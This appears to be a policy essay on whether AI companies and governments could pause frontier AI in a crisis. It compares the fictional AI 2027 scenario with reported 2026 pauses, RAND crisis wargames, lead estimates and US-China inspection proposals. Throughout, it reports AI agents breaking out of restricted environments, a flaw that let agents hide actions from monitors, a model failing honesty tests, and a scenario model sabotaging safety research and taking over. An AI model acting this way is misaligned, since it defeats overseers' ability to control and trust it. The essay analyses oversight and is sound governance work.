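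OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In *AI 2027* the burden falls on the safety team, whose evidence is circumstantial, so OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 while people argue. But OpenAI's rule might not have applied to Agent-4, because it covers security breaches, and a model that deliberately does poor safety research crosses no boundary that a detector could check. The rule also stops only one activity at a time. The chief executive or the board would decide whether to shut down a company's best model altogether.

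A board can replace a chief executive in a day, but the decision may not last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. For much the same reason, the White House in *AI 2027* gives up its plan to replace OpenBrain's chief executive. Employees willing to quit can therefore protect a leader who wants to race, but they could also pressure such a leader to stop.

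The president would have to improvise an order to stop, probably by relying on an older law such as the Defense Production Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, the White House has refused to regulate AI and prefers to have the companies promise to "self-police". In the slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move chips from OpenBrain's rivals to OpenBrain. Using it to halt the leading company would be harder, because the law exists to get things produced, and the company could challenge the order in court. One response in Congress to the year's incidents is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Rep. Lieu's office has publicised.

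Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but only if somebody brings a case, and most of the evidence about a suspect model is inside the company that built it. A break-in at least has a victim outside that company. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face had contained the July intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI recognised its own agents as the intruders. If a system deceives only its developer, nobody outside has a complaint to bring until a whistleblower comes forward.

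### What players in RAND's games asked for

In the four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, one of RAND's "Day After AGI" games, the players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players assume that politics and technology have otherwise changed little.

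In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. By the second turn, the rogue AI agents behind it have spread around the world and begun to seize factories. They don't communicate, so nobody knows their goals.

Smith and colleagues report that players in every run first wanted to know who was responsible, and in particular whether China was involved. They couldn't choose a response until they knew, because the best responses were incompatible. They would treat a Chinese attack as an act of war and move quickly to prevent China from acting in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would want a broad coalition that included China, and if a rogue AI was, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks.

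In the game, players learn who is responsible after a week. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face break-in. A government with several suspects, some of them hostile states, would probably take longer, especially if the AI's developer didn't come forward.

Players next asked whether more attacks were coming. When they couldn't tell, they favoured more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. OpenBrain's leaders instead treat the lack of proof as a reason to continue. This may be because RAND's players have already seen 26 deaths, while OpenBrain's leaders have seen some odd test results and have a rival two months behind.

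Players often found that the government lacked the means to carry out their decisions. They wanted to shut down vulnerable machines and infrastructure, but didn't know which systems were most at risk and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. Private companies own most of the equipment, some of which is made by foreign manufacturers, and players were unsure how the government could coordinate a shutdown with so many firms. They also worried that a compromised machine might not respond to a remote command, so some suggested building in physical off switches. Two groups were concerned that putting these switches in many products could create security and civil rights problems.

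The government would also need data from the owners of private networks, because it has limited ability to watch what an AI does on them. Most people who could study a rogue model quickly work at AI companies. Players therefore wanted a partnership with those companies, which would mean relying on the industry that had built the AI.

Players also lacked plans, and asked for a prepared response to a large attack, a channel to China for discussing rogue AI, and rules of engagement for an enemy that operates mainly on computer networks. They wanted secure communications and backups for services such as finance, food and health care, because the rogue agents might have compromised the normal systems. Since the agents were silent, players also asked for research into what a rogue AI might want and how to talk to it.

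Players wanted to take measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening cyber defences, isolating datacentres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. After learning about the AI agents, all four groups wanted to strike back. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected datacentre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines. Some players thought the threat might justify it, while others feared that people would wreck systems the country needed for its recovery.

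In every run, at least some players also wanted to develop AI for cyber defence faster, and they asked for a plan to keep that research going during an attack, so a disaster caused by AI didn't turn them against AI development as a whole. None of the seven main capabilities and five playbooks that Smith and colleagues list would let the government order a developer to stop training. This is partly because the agents in the scenario have already escaped, and halting training would do nothing about them. Many players thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. The game starts after a response window has closed, so it shows little about how officials would decide while it was still open.

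The findings also come from only 50 players across four runs. Of these, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND's staff drew the findings from notes of the discussions and didn't publish how many players supported each option. The players only gave advice, so the games can't show whether a president would follow it.

In another RAND game, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is a shortcut of this kind. It can vote within weeks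 because a few people can commit both the company and the White House.

By October 2025, RAND had run 52 games of nine scenarios in about a year, according to Girven, who wrote about the series for RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. A later RAND report draws on 26 games of five scenarios, run from June 2025 to February 2026. Two scenarios concern energy, one in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula, and the others are Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. Players have to plan for a possible loss of control over the technology, and also for the collapse of economic stability and public trust in institutions. The report is meant for companies and civil society as well as governments. This wider range is useful because an actual order to stop would affect more people than the security officials in the first games.

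### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI says its first pause came immediately after it traced the Hugging Face break-in to its agents, and covered any research run in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more secure way to run code and then reviewed each type of work separately.

In August OpenAI announced two larger measures. It had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn high scores, and it was holding back its largest planned training run. It cited the break-in and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) describes the Astra slowdown as perhaps the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

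Anthropic stopped some of its own work after its models broke into outside organisations during tests. A September article in Fortune (2026) finds the two companies' explanations similar. Both blamed their reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic also said its Mythos 5 model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet.

OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. A few days later it canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty.

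| Decision | Trigger | Delay | Scope | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts research runs, July | it traces the break-in to its agents on 20 July | none, by its own account | frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet | in stages, with many Astra runs still waiting on 18 August |
| Anthropic halts external cyber tests on 23 July and pauses riskier training environments | its models broke into outside organisations during tests | about three months after the earliest break-in | those tests and environments | training environments resume after several weeks |
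| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | the break-in and Astra's hacking ability | about two weeks at most | latest models meant for release | after two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned run, announced 18 August | the same | no start date given | one run, while smaller ones go ahead | restarts on 28 August |
| OpenAI pauses again, by 25 September | a research model gets online on 20 September | five days at most | work in which its most capable models use tools | 1 October, without internet access |
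| OpenAI calls off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | poor results in safety and alignment tests | acts before release | public release | GPT-6.2 Astra comes out in November |

If OpenAI's two-week pause was over when the company announced it on 18 August, it had begun by 4 August, about two weeks after the company identified its agents. Just over a week before the announcement, according to TechSpot, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down. The threat may have influenced what OpenAI said in public, but the pause would already have been under way.

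In the second half of the year, the companies decided faster after a trigger. OpenAI's agents had been using their message board for weeks before anyone understood it, and Anthropic's earliest break-in dated back to April. In September, OpenAI took at most five days to get from trigger to decision. By then it had the new monitoring rule and a recent example of what could happen if it waited.

Companies' written rules had not prepared them for this. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) points out that most of the framework dates from 2023. According to its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI was also still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents during training and testing. It was already dealing with these incidents without the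 kind of playbook that RAND's players had asked for.

On 23 October OpenAI disclosed that it had resumed training its most advanced models three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The company has also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

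Outsiders learned about the restart after it happened, and the only independent check they could read found gaps in the monitoring. OpenAI may have been right to restart, but nobody outside the company could have objected in time. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, government officials sit on the committee that decides.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it shelved GPT-6.1. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had held back GPT-6.1 because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released Astra a few days before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

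### Would the same measures work at the speed of AI 2027?

In these cases, the companies acted quickly once they understood what had happened, stopped only the riskiest part of their work, and resumed it after improving their security. Fortune (2026) notes that during the August pause OpenAI continued other research and its work on customer products. OpenAI said the August measures came at "great cost" in engineering and delays, and the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. *AI 2027* considers a monitoring budget of 1% of OpenBrain's total computing power. The two percentages have different bases, but OpenAI's figure suggests that a frightened company will devote more computing power to monitoring than the scenario assumes.

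Small, reversible stops have an advantage over a single vote because a mistaken pause of a few days does little harm. Staff can order one on weak evidence, and the company learns how to stop before it has to stop something important. In September 2027 OpenBrain has an emergency shutdown system that nobody proposes using. A company whose teams had already paused work several times might at least have considered it.

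But the faster AI progress is, the more of it happens during each step of the process. At Agent-4's multiplier of 50, about two days of ordinary algorithmic progress would happen in the hour that OpenAI's rule allows for an alert and a decision. About eight months of progress would happen in the five days before the September pause, and nearly two years in a two-week pause. These are upper estimates, because progress may run into diminishing returns. They matter most if the pause is partial, because the rest of the company would keep advancing at that pace.

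The number of alarms would also grow. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, working a combined 7.2 million hours a day. If each copy set off a false top-priority alarm once every million hours, staff would have about seven a day to check, which is manageable. At one every 100,000 hours, there would be 72 a day, or three an hour, and a single team that needed 30 minutes for each could never catch up. The company would have to pause constantly, let AIs judge the alarms, or raise the threshold until it missed real ones. These rates are invented, but a company would face this choice at some rate, and competition would push it away from pausing.

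A partial stop also works less well when one system does most of the work. In 2026 OpenAI could pause its riskiest runs while people kept improving the security around them. In the scenario, Agent-4 does the research, designs its successor and runs the company's cybersecurity, so pausing a few training runs would leave it in control of all three. Only a measure like OpenAI's in September, which covered nearly all work where its most capable models use tools, would have come close to what the worried researchers ask for.

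OpenAI was able to end that measure within 11 days, partly because AI agents did much of the testing. The company expects models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models". A developer that can fix its security within days will probably be using AIs to do it. If it suspects those AIs of being misaligned, it has to use weaker ones and take longer, or rely on the suspect AIs to build the security meant to contain them.

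The reasons for the stops are less reassuring than their speed. Security breaches triggered most of them, and fixing the security was enough to end the pause, regardless of why the agents had tried to get out. A developer that caught its model trying to escape could repeat this process many times without ever concluding that the model was adversarial. OpenBrain's chief executive offers a compromise of more monitoring and almost full speed, which looks much like what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. In the race ending, that compromise leaves Agent-4's goals unchanged.

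GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest to an exception, because OpenAI held it back for how it behaved. But a company can cancel a model's release and still use it internally. In the scenario, the public has no access to Agent-4 in October 2027, so cancelling its release would change nothing. The researchers ask the committee to stop the company from using Agent-4, its best researcher, and the only precedent for that from 2026 is the brief September pause.

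### Planning for the day after

Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages financial services, telecommunications, or power and water supplies. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams work through a range of possible scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. According to the article, many industry experts expect a major AI incident within six to twelve months.

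Such exercises overlap with what RAND's players asked for, which was response plans before a crisis and a way to work with AI companies during one. But if the companies and the government plan separately, each may depend on help that the other hasn't prepared to give. In *AI 2027*, only a small group of officials works on the possibility of a rogue AI, which most of the government considers unlikely. The intelligence agencies worry mainly that such an AI would escape and seek protection from a foreign adversary, and nobody is sure how to prevent this.

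The reported plans mostly cover what to do after the damage is done, including how to educate Congress after a major incident. Such an incident would probably lead Congress to try to slow or shut down AI development, but the planners expect that even then a shutdown would face significant challenges.

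## Can the leader afford to slow down?

The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks. A developer that suspects its best model of scheming might need months, during which a rival could overtake it. In *AI 2027* this fear is decisive because DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. By then both governments believe that a small difference in AI ability will grow into a large military gap. American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead would leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattacks.

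OpenBrain's two-month lead is too short for the slowdown, which takes about three months. The lead would last about four months if OpenBrain only stood still, because DeepCent has half as much computing power and moves at about half the speed. But replacing Agent-4 with a weaker model uses up the lead sooner.

The leaders' argument also assumes that a lost lead stays lost. In the slowdown ending, the pooled American chips soon put OpenBrain ahead again.

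### A rule for choosing

The committee has to weigh an AI takeover against a rival's win. A simple rule is to slow down if

fall in takeover risk > chance of losing the lead × how bad a rival's win would be

where the last quantity is a share of the harm that a takeover would do. The fall in takeover risk depends on how strongly the committee suspects its AI, since slowing down to repair a well-behaved system prevents nothing.

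In an example with invented figures, a misaligned AI has an 80% chance of taking over if the company races and a 30% chance if it slows down. Slowing down loses the lead half the time, and a rival's win is 30% as bad as a takeover. The expected harm from slowing down therefore equals 15 percentage points of takeover risk (0.5 × 0.3). Slowing down reduces takeover risk by 50 points if the AI is certainly misaligned, and by proportionally less if the committee is unsure. The harm and the benefit are equal if the committee thinks misalignment is 30% likely, because 30% of 50 is 15.

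In the earlier example about evidence, one alarm from an unreliable detector raised a committee member's belief that the system was scheming from 20% to 43%. That is enough to change the decision. A committee at 20% should race, because slowing down would remove only 10 points of risk, but at 43% it should slow down, because that would remove more than 21 points.

The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change.

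| Situation (all figures invented) | Chance that slowing loses the lead | Harm of a rival's win, as a share of a takeover | Belief in misalignment needed to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The rival's AI may be misaligned too | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| The rival slows down as well | 10% | 30% | 6% |
| The leader is far ahead | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| The leader is barely ahead | 90% | 30% | 54% |

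The second row assumes that one rival victory in five ends in a takeover by the rival's own AI, so the average harm from a rival victory is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The committee at 43% would now race. This is awkward because companies train their systems in similar ways, so evidence of misalignment in OpenBrain's AI is also some evidence of it in DeepCent's. The same finding gives the committee a reason to stop and a reason to fear a rival that doesn't. It also gives the rival a reason to stop, if the rival hears about it and believes it.

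Someone who thinks a rival's win would be as bad as a takeover has no reason to slow down in this example, even if the AI is certainly misaligned, because slowing down would lose 50 points and gain at most 50. Many disagreements that sound like disputes about evidence may come from different views of how bad a rival's win would be compared with a takeover.

The rule is crude. It assumes that a company that races always keeps its lead, and it counts some harm twice, because China can't win if OpenBrain's AI has already taken over. Both simplifications make racing look better than it is. Leaving out the economic cost of a slowdown makes racing look worse.

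It also treats the choice as all or nothing. A committee that sees a 20% chance of scheming could first pause for two weeks to run more tests. Suppose the pause has a 5% chance of losing the lead, which lowers the expected result by 1.5 points, and the tests expose a scheming system half the time and never raise false alarms. The committee then has a 10% chance of catching a schemer, and each catch gains 35 points (the 50 that a full slowdown gains, minus the 15 it loses). The pause gains 3.5 points on average, more than twice the 1.5 it loses. A short pause can therefore make sense even for people who would vote against a long one.

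### How long real leads are

Two months is about right for the leader's lead over rival American companies but too short for its lead over China. *AI 2027* depicts the reverse, with OpenBrain well ahead of its American rivals and the Chinese company DeepCent close behind.

The lead among AI companies changes quickly. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has held it for about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months. These figures cover models that outsiders can test. A company may be further ahead in private, as Anthropic was for six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview.

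China has been further behind. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, puts the gap at six and a half months.

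Other measurements in 2026 seemed to show the lead disappearing. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat two leading American models at front-end coding, the programming that produces what users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the release had reset the race overnight. In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on the LiveBench test, down from 9% in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

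Neither result is good evidence that the gap, measured in months, had closed. Front-end coding is only one skill, and a 3% difference on one test (81.1 against 83.4) is a poor measure of how long the weaker side needs to catch up. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. CAISI warned that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability was especially uncertain because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

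By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and says the gap could reach nine. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other Asian countries, and the United States had tightened its rules against this. American companies had also made it harder to train a model on the answers of a better one, a practice called *distillation*.

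Converting scores into months is uncertain. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was eight points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

Still, most of these estimates give the United States about six months in which it could slow down, twice the three-month maximum that Marius Hobbhahn proposed. A single American company has about seven weeks. In the invented example, the country would be in the row for a leader far ahead, where a 12% belief in misalignment is enough to justify slowing down. A company acting alone would be in the row for a leader barely ahead, where even the committee at 43% should race. The company's threshold for slowing down would be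 lower if it thought a win by an American competitor would be less harmful than a win by China.

The national lead could turn out to be longer or shorter than six months. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not have kept up without American help, and the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power. In *AI 2027* the ratio is only seven to one. If Chinese progress depends partly on distilling American models, an American slowdown would slow China as well. But theft could wipe out the lead at once, as Christiano fears.

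### What the companies have asked for

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do, used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version had dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If "significant" means more than a couple of months, few companies have had such a lead since early 2024. Even after the change, Anthropic made a partial stop in July.

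A company that can't stop alone can still call for all developers to stop together. In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of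 the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

The signatories said that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off slowing down together. The invented example suggests a more hopeful situation, in which a committee at 20% should race if its rival races but slow down if its rival does, because the threshold then falls to 6%. Such a company would stop without being forced if it had good evidence that the others were stopping too. A company that cares mainly about winning the market is in a true prisoner's dilemma, and would keep racing unless someone made it stop.

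It's hard to tell from outside which kind of company the signatories work for. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who says technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. The companies also have a great deal to lose, since roughly 40% of the value of the stock market depends on expectations about AI.

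The appeals became more urgent in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

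Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed first placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordinating across the industry, and then cooperating globally, and that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. Outside evaluators would give a cautious company some of the evidence it needs about its competitors, but this first step doesn't slow anyone down.

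Amodei also argued that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead, so democracies should keep the lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), questions whether any lead would ever be large enough. She asked people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?" and got no clear answer. In practice, she writes, the answer seems to be that a bigger lead is always better, and one way to extend it is to speed up American AI, including by letting AI improve itself. A country that races ahead so that it can later slow down could therefore never do so.

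Qian blames perceptions more than measurements. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, but people in Washington still describe China as catching up. She thinks they mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful abilities, and generalize from single examples. In the rule's terms, people's estimate of the chance of losing the lead doesn't fall as the lead grows. Likewise, in the race ending of *AI 2027*, no lead is ever judged the right size to use for slowing down.

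Her argument is strongest against people who want a larger lead without naming a number, and weaker against someone who can say how many months a safety investigation would take. If a developer needs three months and has a six-month lead, the remaining question is how sure it can be that the lead is that long.

### What the governments have answered

The American government has refused to slow down, citing China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese wouldn't, and added, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." Taken literally, that means a rival's win would be at least as bad as an AI takeover, in which case no evidence of misalignment would justify slowing down.

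The administration has nevertheless held back some models. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls, and the government made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted who could use finished models, but the companies could still train better ones.

Talks between the U.S. and China have gone further than they do in the scenario's 2027. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) presents both governments' statements, which are almost the same except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for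 AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

Bessent set out what he expected from it on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US and China would share good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of the technology. He didn't mention slowing down.

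At the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said that AI needed careful handling but that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that would stifle it, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) report. The next day, Bessent announced the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough.

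RAND's players wanted a way to talk to China about rogue AI, and the governments have now agreed to create an incident channel, which could matter in a response window. If OpenBrain's committee could show China its evidence against Agent-4, Chinese leaders would have reason to doubt their own system and slow down too. But a government that thinks every month counts might hesitate to share that evidence, because doing so would also reveal that the front-runner was in trouble.

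American restrictions on China's access to AI technology lengthen the American lead, which makes it less risky for the United States to slow down alone, but they also make it harder for the two countries to agree to slow down together. Washington tightened the restrictions days before the Shenzhen summit, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Beijing as considering retaliation.

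### Could the two countries check on each other?

A treaty helps the leader only if the leader can tell whether the rival is complying. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argue that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance now. They reply to sceptics who think verification needs technology that doesn't exist yet. The sceptics expect countries to reject any monitoring that could leak trade secrets, and believe that monitoring designed to protect those secrets is still too easy for a government to fool, for instance if China faked the records of what its chips were computing.

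Choussat and Khoja would use people instead, an approach they call *whole-lab inspection*. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. Companies already log most of this for their own purposes. Inspectors could also question staff and examine the hardware. With that much access, they could enforce specific limits, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own, or caps on how long agents may work unsupervised.

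The two countries would count chips to find hidden projects. A few companies make nearly all of them, so inspectors could compare production and sales records with the chips each side declares, and check the result against satellite images and electricity use. Choussat and Khoja compare the scheme to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

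Some chips would probably escape the count. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project estimates that a country with 5% of its former computing power in secret datacentres could do research at about 5% of its former speed. A country that cheated this way would gain less than five days of ordinary progress during a three-month pause, but six months during a ten-year pause like the one in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Six months is about the size of the current American lead. Imperfect inspection may therefore be adequate for a short slowdown but not for a long one.

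The leader doesn't need certainty either. In the invented example, suppose slowing down carries a 10% chance of losing the lead if the rival complies and a 50% chance if it cheats. A committee that thinks there is a 20% chance its AI is misaligned should accept the treaty unless it thinks the chance of cheating is above 58%. This assumes that a secret cheat is no more dangerous than an open competitor. That is optimistic, because the leader would notice an open competitor sooner.

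The inspectors would see many trade secrets, but Choussat and Khoja argue that spies and hackers can steal those secrets anyway, through bribed employees or software flaws. If that is true, inspections would do the United States little harm, but its lead in algorithms is also less secure than estimates of it in months suggest, leaving its advantage in chips. American companies and officials who think they can protect their secrets have no reason to accept this argument.

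Counting chips is also harder than counting warheads. Chinese companies have rented computing power in datacentres elsewhere in Asia, so inspectors would need access to countries that aren't part of the deal. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei chips, so China would have to open its chip industry to inspection as well.

Choussat and Khoja think that if either country refused inspections, the other could still slow it down with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. In Intelligence Rising, such attacks never helped.

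Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could use a company's own AI agents to search its records for violations. That wouldn't be safe after a discovery like OpenBrain's, if the company's best model were suspected of being misaligned. They also believe that a domestic shock could bring inspections into force quickly, but extending them abroad would mean choosing inspectors, agreeing on access and counting the chips in perhaps three months.

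In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs are confident by December 2027 that a strict scheme using devices that report what each chip is doing would be technically feasible, but the two governments still don't reach a deal. The United States tightens its export controls and puts location trackers in its chips, and the race continues.
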